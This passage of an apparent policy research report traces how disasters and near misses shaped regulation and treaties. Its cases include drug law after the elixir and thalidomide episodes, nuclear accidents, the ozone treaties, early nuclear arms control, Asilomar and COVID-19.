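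The deaths had a much clearer effect on the bill's contents. Cavers called them "directly responsible" for a section, absent from all the earlier bills, that required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. He thought the disaster could have happened even if Congress had passed the original bill in 1933, although the FDA would have had stronger legal grounds to seize the elixir. Copeland introduced the requirement as a separate bill within a few months of the deaths. The Senate later passed it without debate, and the House added a similar version to the main bill.

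This is a partial exception to Kingdon's rule that a proposal needs years of discussion before it can be used. The most famous part of the 1938 Act was new, but it was added to a nearly finished bill, and officials may already have thought about it. Asterisk magazine's review of Daniel Carpenter's 2010 book *Reputation and Power* reports that the FDA had been seeking the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. Cavers remembered that the drafters had orders to keep the FDA as a police force that acted after the event, and he thought a licensing system would have been politically impossible. Both accounts can be true if officials wanted the power but did not expect Congress to grant it.

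Carpenter argues in the book that the FDA and its allies in Congress did more than the tragedies to produce the laws of 1938 and 1962. According to Asterisk, the elixir deaths received little news coverage at first, and most of the victims were African-American men, whom newspapers largely ignored. Sympathy grew after an official report described the death of a young white girl. The Reason Foundation's review of the book adds that Wallace circulated photographs of a six-year-old victim while the FDA argued for licensing new drugs. On this account, the officials acted as policy entrepreneurs who had to draw attention to the disaster before they could use it to push for legislation.

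The section on new drugs took effect the day Roosevelt signed the Act, and most of the rest a year later. Under that section, a company could start selling a new drug without explicit approval sixty days after applying, unless the government objected. The government could extend its review to 180 days.

### Thalidomide and a bill about drug prices

In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, thought the safety data were poor. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day review period each time. Early in 1961 she noticed a letter in a British medical journal that reported nerve damage in patients taking the drug, and she asked Merrell for more evidence.

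Neither Kelsey nor Merrell knew of the worst danger. In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer took it off the market. Thousands of children had been born with malformed limbs or other injuries. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, stresses that Merrell did so voluntarily and that the FDA learned of the birth defects at the same time as the public. The United States narrowly avoided a disaster that the 1938 law had given Kelsey the means to prevent.

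Meanwhile, a bill to change that law was failing in Congress for unrelated reasons. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had opened hearings in December 1959 because he thought drug companies were overcharging. His bill of April 1961 would have required them to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years and to prove that new drugs worked. The industry opposed it, and by June 1962 other senators had removed most of what Kefauver wanted.

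On 15 July, the *Washington Post* published an article by Morton Mintz about Kelsey, the "heroine" who had kept thalidomide off the American market. Most Americans had never heard of her. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed a strengthened bill in October. According to Asterisk, Carpenter found that Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to Mintz to rescue the bill.

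The timing strongly suggests that thalidomide changed the outcome. The bill had been weakening for months but regained its strength within weeks, and Kefauver's staff chose the story because they expected it to help the bill. The evidence is stronger than it is for 1938, when the bill was already close to passing.

But the law only partly matched the danger, because it required proof that a drug was effective, and thalidomide was an effective sedative that was unsafe. The law also left out Kefauver's original plan to lower prices through patent licensing. The episode resembles Kingdon's account of solutions in search of a problem, since thalidomide revived a proposal that Kefauver had designed for an earlier problem.

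Critics of the 1962 law can reasonably say that the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the market under the weaker rules. Supporters can reply that this had depended on one stubborn reviewer, and that a less careful one might have let sixty days pass, which would have cleared the drug automatically. The 1962 law required the FDA's positive approval instead. The 1938 Act had also exempted drugs used for experiments, and Merrell had used this exemption to send thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors, some of whose patients were pregnant. The 1962 law closed this gap by letting the FDA regulate clinical trials.

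Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October 1962. The requirement to prove effectiveness applied to new drugs at once, but companies had two years before it applied to drugs the FDA had cleared since 1938.

### Three Mile Island

The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania could have learned from an earlier accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and cooling water escaped. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both plants' reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could be serious. The company had still not sent new instructions to its customers when the same sequence began at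 Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979.

This time part of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and nobody died immediately, but officials contradicted one another and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. In Slovic's terms, the accident had high signal value because it suggested that something worse could happen at other plants.

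President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the main problems lay with people and organisations rather than equipment. Operators were poorly trained, control rooms were confusing, and neither the companies nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had learned from earlier incidents. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter declined, but the NRC tightened its requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans.

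The emergency planning rule shows that the response to an accident can draw on work done before it. In December 1978, three months before the accident, a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended plans for protecting people within about ten miles of a reactor and food supplies within about fifty. The accident gave the NRC a reason to make these distances binding, which it did in a rule adopted in August 1980 and effective that November.

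The electricity companies responded in a more unusual way, by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in December 1979. They had announced it before the Kemeny Commission reported, and the commission suggested it as a way to enforce higher standards. INPO inspected plants, compared their performance and used the results to embarrass managers whose plants did badly. The companies partly hoped to avoid heavier government regulation, but they also had an interest in one another's safety, because an accident at a badly run plant could force well-run plants to close. Although INPO was voluntary, this shared interest made it hard for a company to ignore.

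No treaty followed the Three Mile Island accident. It had not sent fallout into another country, and the United States could correct its own training and regulation without other countries' agreement. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and opponents of nuclear power demonstrated in Germany. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-affiliated body for nuclear cooperation, reviewed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending teams to inspect plants when governments invited them.

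### Chernobyl and two fast treaties

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet specialists already had evidence that the design was dangerous. In 1983, tests on a similar reactor in Lithuania had shown that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers knew this but still had not corrected the flaw when operators at Chernobyl pressed the shutdown button just before the explosion.

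The Soviet government told other countries nothing about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish officials asked, after workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected unusual radiation on 28 April 1986. Radioactive material spread over much of Europe. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and later resettled about 210,000 more.

On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the IAEA adopted two conventions at a special session in Vienna. One requires a government to notify others quickly of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. The other sets out how governments request and provide help. The first entered into force on 27 October 1986, and the second in February 1987.

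Chatham House, a policy institute in London, writes that Cold War tensions had blocked such binding conventions before Chernobyl. It credits the IAEA with providing a place to negotiate, and the accident with drawing attention to a danger that crossed borders. The records support both points. The IAEA had also done much of the drafting in advance. After Three Mile Island, its experts wrote voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance, published in 1984, and on reporting accidents and exchanging information, published in 1985. In the summer of 1986, government experts turned these guidelines into treaties in about four weeks.

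The Soviet Union had come to support an international system of prompt warnings, which Mikhail Gorbachev proposed in a televised speech on 14 May. His government had just damaged its reputation by concealing an accident, and promising to report future ones was an easy way to repair it. Other governments gained a right to information without having to change their own reactors.

Governments agreed quickly partly because the conventions required little of them. The conventions dealt with the failure to warn neighbours, not with the design and operating faults that had caused the explosion. A treaty on the safety of reactors themselves, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, took until June 1994, more than eight years after the accident, and entered into force in October 1996. Even that treaty relies mainly on governments reporting to one another and questioning each other's reports. Plant operators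 moved somewhat faster, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, which applied INPO's method of mutual inspection internationally.

### Why Fukushima produced only an action plan

Engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated in 2008 that a tsunami more than fifteen metres high could reach the company's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company asked for more research and did not build a higher sea wall. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan rated the accident level 7, the highest on the international scale and the same rating as Chernobyl.

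The IAEA's member states endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September 2011, about six months after the Fukushima accident. They acted almost as quickly as they had after Chernobyl in 1986, but the plan was not binding. It dropped an early proposal to inspect randomly chosen plants and instead encouraged states to invite inspectors. Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required safety improvements at existing plants as well as new ones. Russia and the United States opposed it, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

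Chernobyl exposed a gap in international law that governments could close cheaply. This is a better explanation for the different response to Chernobyl than the severity rating or the IAEA alone, which also existed in 1979 and 2011. By 2011 governments had already closed that gap, and Japan reported its accident under the convention that Chernobyl had prompted. The remaining proposals would have cost money and given outsiders more power over national regulators. Most of the radioactive material from Fukushima also blew out over the Pacific, so fewer governments could say that their own territory had suffered.

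This explanation also fits Three Mile Island, where the harm stayed within one country and no obvious gap in international law appeared. But three accidents are too few to establish which conditions mattered most. At the time of Chernobyl, the Soviet Union also had a new leader who wanted to seem open, and a different leader might have refused to negotiate.

The Fukushima accident led to binding rules in Japan. The old regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the 1994 convention required governments to keep regulation and promotion effectively separate. In June 2012 the Japanese parliament passed a law to create a more independent regulator, and new safety standards took effect in July 2013. Researchers would miss this response if they looked only for treaties, and would miss the treaties after Chernobyl if they looked only at American law.

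### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Governments had been arguing about ozone-depleting chemicals for more than ten years when scientists discovered the ozone hole. A treaty to control the chemicals followed the discovery, but the popular story leaves out the earlier dispute.

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then releases it, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Because the ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, losing it would cause more skin cancer.

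Chemical companies objected that nobody had observed any such loss. This objection delayed most regulation, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when ozone loss was still a theory supported by laboratory work, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar restrictions. These governments acted before a disaster, as Schubert would expect. But CFC production for other uses kept growing, and spray cans were the easiest use to ban because companies could switch to other propellants.

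International talks under the United Nations Environment Programme began in 1982. Finland, Sweden and Norway proposed controls on CFCs in 1983, and the United States and Canada later joined them in calling for a worldwide restriction on sprays. The European Community, whose companies made a large share of the world's CFCs, preferred a limit on production capacity. European factories were operating well below capacity, so they could have kept increasing production under that limit. Neither side would accept the other's plan.

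On 22 March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. They also agreed to resume talks on a protocol with controls, aiming to finish it in 1987. On 16 May, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their finding that spring ozone over the station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. The discovery of the ozone hole was therefore published fifty-five days too late to have caused the Vienna Convention or the decision to negotiate a protocol.

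The hole could still have influenced the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987. The protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. This went much further than the proposals of 1985, and the discovery of the hole is an obvious possible reason.

The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, rejected that explanation in his book *Ozone Diplomacy*. Scientists had not yet agreed whether CFCs, changes in Antarctic winds or the solar cycle had caused the hole. Computer models had not predicted it, so anyone who relied on the hole risked losing the argument if the cause turned out to be natural. According to Benedick, the negotiators worked from forecasts of global ozone loss and left the hole aside.

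The timing of the scientific results supports him. Researchers flew instruments into the hole from Chile in August and September 1987 and found strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. They announced their results on 30 September, two weeks after governments signed the protocol.

But Benedick was describing the arguments delegates used in the room, which may have differed from their reasons for attending. Newspapers had published satellite images of the hole, and ministers knew that voters had seen them. A delegate could follow an agreement not to discuss Antarctica and still fear going home without a treaty. Benedick also had a reason to emphasise diplomacy, since he had led much of it. I think his account makes it unlikely that the hole was the main argument for the treaty, but it does not show that the treaty would have been as strong without the hole.

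American domestic law offers a competing explanation. In 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs further. The settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to do so. American manufacturers thus faced possible new rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors. They preferred a treaty that bound everyone, and in September 1986 their main lobbying group accepted international limits on the growth of CFC use.

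### Substitutes for CFCs

In 1986 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, knew which chemicals might work as substitutes but was not yet making them on the necessary scale. It had studied alternatives in the late 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth producing. Some accounts give DuPont most of the credit on the theory that it already had profitable substitutes and wanted the treaty to create a market for them, which is too simple given this timing.

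DuPont also opposed a rapid ban when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. But in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, days after a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and that CFCs were largely to blame. The prospect of substitutes made the Montreal cuts affordable, while the treaty and the new evidence gave companies a reason to finish developing those substitutes.

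The Montreal Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and required regular reviews at which governments could tighten the limits. In June 1990 governments used a review to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and they created a fund to help poorer countries comply. By then scientists had explained the ozone hole, so negotiators could cite it openly. The hole probably had its greatest effect on these later, stricter rules.

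Collingridge's dilemma is less severe when a treaty works this way. Governments began with a limit they could defend on uncertain evidence and tightened it as they learned more. They could do this because the ozone layer deteriorated over decades and a few companies made most of the world's CFCs.

### How long the responses took

The table measures each lag from the shock. For thalidomide, the lag starts in November 1961, when the birth defects became known in Europe. American newspapers did not cover the story prominently until July 1962, less than three months before the law.

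| Shock | Proposal already waiting | Response | Lag to adoption | Lag to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths, October 1937 | Drug bill of 1933, without the section on new drugs | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months | 8 months for new drugs, 20 for most of the Act |
| Thalidomide, November 1961 | Kefauver's bill of 1961 | Drug amendments, October 1962 | 11 months | 11 months for new drugs, 35 for drugs already cleared |
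| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Task force report of December 1978 | NRC emergency planning rule, August 1980 | 17 months | 19 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | IAEA guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions on notification and assistance, September 1986 | 5 months | 6 and 10 months |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Stronger international inspections | IAEA Action Plan, September 2011 | 6 months | Never binding |
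| Fukushima, within Japan | Separation of regulator and promoter | Law creating a new regulator, June 2012 | 15 months | 28 months for the new safety standards |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Nordic proposal of 1983 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | 43 months |

Governments acted more slowly than these lags suggest. The Montreal Protocol came twenty-eight months after the discovery of the hole but more than thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. The 1938 Act came eight months after the deaths but five years after the first bill. Much of the work preceded the shock, as Kingdon would predict, though the elixir case shows that legislators can still add an important new idea at the end.

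The fastest binding response was also among the least demanding, since telling neighbouring countries about an accident is much easier than rebuilding a reactor. The treaty requiring countries to give notice of nuclear accidents entered into force six months after Chernobyl, while the treaty on reactor safety took ten and a half years.

### What the records can and cannot establish

Process tracing is good at ruling out causes. A shock cannot have caused a decision that came before it, and dated drafts show whether a clause existed before anyone died. The records are much less helpful for judging what would have happened without the shock. To judge whether the drug bill would have passed in 1938 without the elixir deaths, a historian has to rely on how it was faring before them. Records also preserve the reasons people gave, which may not be all the reasons they had. For example, a senator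 who voted for a drug law because he feared blame for the next poisoning had little reason to write that down.

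## Case histories of nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and COVID-19

Most of the shocks described so far led to a binding rule, and somebody had usually drafted much of it beforehand. Nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and COVID-19 do not fit this pattern. The destruction of Hiroshima caused intense alarm, but governments could not agree on how to control the bomb. Biologists restricted their own experiments in the 1970s, although nobody had fallen ill from them. COVID-19 killed millions, many of them in countries with detailed pandemic plans, and the treaty that followed is still not in force.

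### The first plan to control the bomb

American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. Within a year, the United States had proposed giving up a weapon only it possessed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that no other weapon attracted such radical proposals in the 1940s. They attribute these proposals to public fear, the experience of a terrible war, the founding of the United Nations and lobbying by the physicists who had built the bomb.

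Secrecy kept almost everyone from preparing a proposal to regulate nuclear weapons in advance. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to open talks with the Soviet Union, Churchill complained that Bohr was close to "mortal crimes". Few officials knew about the atomic bomb until the bombing of Hiroshima, and the first detailed plan for regulation came seven months later.

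That plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted much of it. He and his colleagues thought inspection alone could not stop governments from misusing their own atomic plants, so they proposed that a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and every facility that could make material for bombs. The agency would spread these facilities across many countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

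The report also had a technical weakness, because its plan still let governments run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which Oppenheimer hoped to make useless for bombs by adding another isotope. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that denaturing was impractical.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counterproposal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and changed it substantially. On 14 June 1946, he told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

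| Issue | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet atomic resources | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end of the process | Within three months of the treaty's entry into force |
| Oversight | An international authority runs the dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest | A committee under the Security Council monitors compliance |
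| Punishment | Swift and international, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own law |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, explained to Truman why the Soviet Union would object to the order of steps the Americans proposed. Its only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to give up both at the start, while the United States went on making bombs. If the Americans then abandoned the process, they would have learned a great deal while giving up little.

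We can illustrate how much trust this required with invented numbers. Suppose a completed agreement was worth 10 to Soviet leaders, a refusal was worth 0, and an agreement that collapsed after they had revealed their mines and laboratories was worth −20. If *p* is the chance that the United States would complete the process, they should accept only if 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) is above zero, so *p* must exceed two-thirds. Gromyko's sequence reversed the problem, because American leaders would have had to destroy their bombs first and then trust the Soviet Union not to build any. Smaller steps can reduce the risk at each stage, but a map of uranium mines is useful to an attacker as soon as it exists.

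Better sequencing could not have solved the problem of inspection either. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned where to attack the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied Washington without Moscow seeing it as an existential threat.

Baruch focused on the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation at the United Nations would collapse anyway, and other countries could respond as they liked. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was crucial, which left him little room to compromise.

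In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which diplomats understood as a veto. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum post, negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

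### Why alarm did not produce control

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes would each probably have been enough to produce the failure. One was that the officials who could have made a deal worried less about an arms race than the public did about the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and would need many years to catch up. Stalin committed his country to building a bomb and did not seem to fear the competition. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

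Fear of the bomb did not lead most Americans to support a workable plan for controlling it. In September 1945 about 70 per cent did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent expected other countries to build one soon. In October, 67 per cent wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, which nobody could have enforced, but only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council. Reports of Soviet spies in February 1946 made many Americans more worried about losing the secret and less willing to cooperate.

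Secrecy also kept the American government from understanding its own nuclear strength. President Truman did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. A war plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force would have 196, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, a binding domestic law that created a civilian commission to run the American nuclear programme. The Act determined who would control the bombs but did not limit their number. The campaign for civilian control also took up time that scientists could have spent on the international plan.

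It is reasonable to doubt that the failure was overdetermined, because the United States never offered a deal in which both sides took similar risks, and nobody can be sure that Stalin would have refused one. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side, and they cite a suggestion that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. But Stalin opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and it is hard to see an American government giving up its bombs without inspections.

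### The Cuban Missile Crisis and the treaties that followed

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came close to a war that neither wanted. The crisis frightened both men, and they had the power to act. The Option Space, a newsletter, argues that this near miss led to the hotline and the test ban of 1963, and then helped make possible the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on strategic missiles in 1972. The crisis explains the 1963 agreements much better than the later ones.

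The evidence is strongest for the hotline. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and Soviet officials later broadcast messages on the radio to save time. Arms control specialists had already suggested a direct line between the two capitals. It was cheap, it required no inspectors and neither country had to give up a weapon. The two governments agreed to it in June 1963, eight months after the crisis.

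Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958, four years after fallout from an American test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. They stalled over inspection, as the 1946 talks had. An underground explosion can resemble an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a ban that exempted underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected it, then accepted essentially the same proposal in July 1963.

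The proposal had hardly changed, so something must have changed in Moscow, and the crisis is an obvious candidate. On 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, Kennedy wrote to him that they should give priority to a test ban and to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But Khrushchev was also breaking with China, which was developing a bomb and opposed the treaty, and both governments faced public anger about fallout. In the months after the crisis, the two sides argued about how many inspections a complete ban would require and never agreed. The crisis probably made both leaders more eager for an agreement, but they reached one only by leaving out underground tests, which both countries continued for almost thirty years.

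The Cuban missile crisis explains much less about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland had proposed the idea in 1958, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unanimously in December 1961. Negotiations took until 1968, partly because the Soviet Union feared that West Germany would gain some control over NATO's nuclear weapons. China's first test in 1964 gave both superpowers a more recent reason to want a treaty. The effect of the crisis is clearer in Latin America, where five presidents called for a regional ban on nuclear weapons in April 1963, and governments signed one in 1967.

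The crisis may also have made the arms race worse. Some historians think Soviet leaders blamed their retreat on having fewer missiles and became more determined to catch up. In 1972, when the two countries agreed to limit some of these missiles, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the failure of 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks.

### Recombinant DNA and the meeting at Asilomar

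Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, so many more laboratories could soon attempt such work.

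In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions that matched its risk.

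They wanted the riskier experiments to use both sealed cabinets and special laboratories, which would make it hard for bacteria to escape, and weakened strains, which would be unlikely to survive if they did. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted guidelines along these lines in June 1976, twenty-three months after the letter. For some experiments, it required strains of which no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

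Biologists could pause recombinant DNA research more easily than the nuclear powers could stop their work. Few laboratories could yet use the technique, and most of them depended on government grants. A pause of a few months did them little harm, and the technique's commercial value was still uncertain. Biologists could also detect some cheating without inspectors, because a scientist who broke the moratorium would gain little unless they published the result. They could then resume their research by using the weakened bacteria.

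The scientists at Asilomar also had selfish reasons to cooperate. Lawyers there warned them that they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill, and many biologists feared that Congress would impose stricter rules if they did nothing.

### Objections to Asilomar as a model

The organisers kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This helped the participants agree in less than four days, but it excluded some of the gravest dangers. The Soviet government, which had signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, was secretly starting a programme to make such weapons more dangerous with genetic engineering. A voluntary agreement among scientists who wanted to publish their work could not restrain that programme.

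Critics also complained that the people creating the risk had written the rules. Laboratory technicians and nearby residents had little say. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory and asked for a pause in the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them. The panel allowed the work with some extra precautions. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to them, but biologists lobbied against the bills and none passed.

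The NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1979, and by the early 1980s the guidelines exempted most experiments. This could be an example of the normalization of deviance, but new safety findings support the view that the NIH was learning. Its researchers had put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and given the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. Competition may also have contributed, because Genentech had produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978 and American scientists worried about losing ground to laboratories abroad.

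It is unclear whether Asilomar made anyone safer. Nobody has traced a disease outbreak to the kinds of experiment that worried Berg. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the moratorium a mistake. As with Y2K, the precautions may have prevented harm, or there may have been little harm to prevent. The episode is better evidence that a profession can restrain itself before a disaster than that it needed to.

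### South Korea after MERS

MERS, a coronavirus disease, reached South Korea in May 2015 with a man returning from the Middle East. He visited several hospitals before doctors diagnosed him. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Officials withheld the names of the affected hospitals for more than two weeks, so patients and visitors continued to enter them.

The government's failures led to reforms. Parliament allowed health officials to use phone location data and credit card records to trace patients, and required them to tell the public where infected people had been. The government raised the rank of the head of its disease control agency and created a faster way to approve new tests in an emergency.

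South Korea and the United States both reported their first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020. A week later, Korean officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to start work on tests, and the government approved the first commercial test on 4 February. In the United States, the official test was faulty, and regulators did not make it easier for other laboratories to use their own tests until 29 February. By the end of 2020, about 900 South Koreans and 350,000 Americans had died of COVID-19, which made the American death rate about sixty times as high.

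The United States and Britain both had pandemic plans before COVID-19. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked them first and second among 195 countries for preparedness. British officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016, in Exercise Alice, and its recommendations included writing a briefing on South Korea's outbreak. But Britain's main plan was for influenza, and the official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

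Experience of an earlier outbreak only partly explains how well countries handled COVID-19. Canada lost 44 people to SARS in 2003 and created a national public health agency in response, but its COVID-19 death rate in 2020 was more than twenty times South Korea's. New Zealand had experienced no comparable outbreak, yet it had only about 25 deaths that year, helped by its isolation and a strict border closure. South Korea may have benefited because COVID-19 arrived only five years after its MERS outbreak, when its new legal powers were in place and many officials remembered the earlier outbreak. Those powers also reduced patients' privacy, because neighbours could sometimes identify them from the published details of their movements.

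### Attention to COVID-19 in the United States

DeLeo and colleagues argued that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It fully met only one of his four criteria, the one about harm, and policymakers knew about it before the public did.

COVID-19 still drew enormous attention. The researchers counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* for each quarter from the start of 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, and compared them with case numbers for COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, avian influenza and swine influenza. They report that each additional 1.7 million or so COVID-19 cases raised mentions in Congress by almost 70 per cent and newspaper stories by more than 300 per cent.

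Those percentages understate the increases implied by the model. They treat the coefficients, 0.706 and 3.394, as proportional changes, but in this kind of model a coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the expected count. The first therefore implies that mentions in Congress doubled (e^0.706 ≈ 2.03), and the second that newspaper stories increased almost thirtyfold. Both estimates are rough because the data cover only nine months of the pandemic.

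Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020. These laws paid for tests, treatment and economic relief or made existing programmes more flexible, but none was meant to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues think that a long crisis can open several policy windows and that governments tend to use them for relief while people are still suffering. They also suggest that remote work left members of Congress fewer chances to exchange ideas.

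A prediction that Congress would reform public health once the COVID-19 pandemic receded looks too optimistic so far. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025.

### The amended health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

The International Health Regulations are the main binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks that could spread across borders. Governments rewrote them in 2005, two years after SARS, which killed fewer than 800 people. The next major revision, after COVID-19, took more than four years, even though the pandemic caused between 19.2 million and 36.3 million excess deaths, according to estimates cited by Chatham House.

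Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and these took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. A new committee helps governments comply but cannot punish them. WHO still cannot investigate an outbreak inside a country without its government's consent. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left the organisation in January 2026.

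Governments also negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, and adopted it on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but adoption did not bind any country. Governments can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and it will enter into force only after sixty of them have ratified it.

Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and companies that used them would provide some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments in return. Without such an arrangement, countries may withhold samples. Indonesia did so with avian influenza in 2007 because foreign companies were using its samples to develop vaccines that it might not be able to afford. WHO members had a model for the annex in the sharing system they agreed on in 2011, but it covered only pandemic influenza.

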